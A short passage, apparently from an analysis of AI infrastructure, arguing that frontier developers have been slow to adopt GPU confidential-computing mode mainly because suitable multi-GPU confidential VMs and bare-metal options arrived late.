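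The late arrival of suitable products probably explains more about why frontier developers haven't adopted CC mode than debugging does, and none has publicly given debugging as its reason. Azure and Google still list only single-GPU confidential VMs, which are too small for a leading model. Software support for eight Blackwell GPUs in one confidential VM came well after the chips, and NVIDIA announced its bare-metal option for frontier developers only in October 2026. Until then, a developer that wanted to hide a leading model from a hyperscaler had to arrange most of the system privately with the host.
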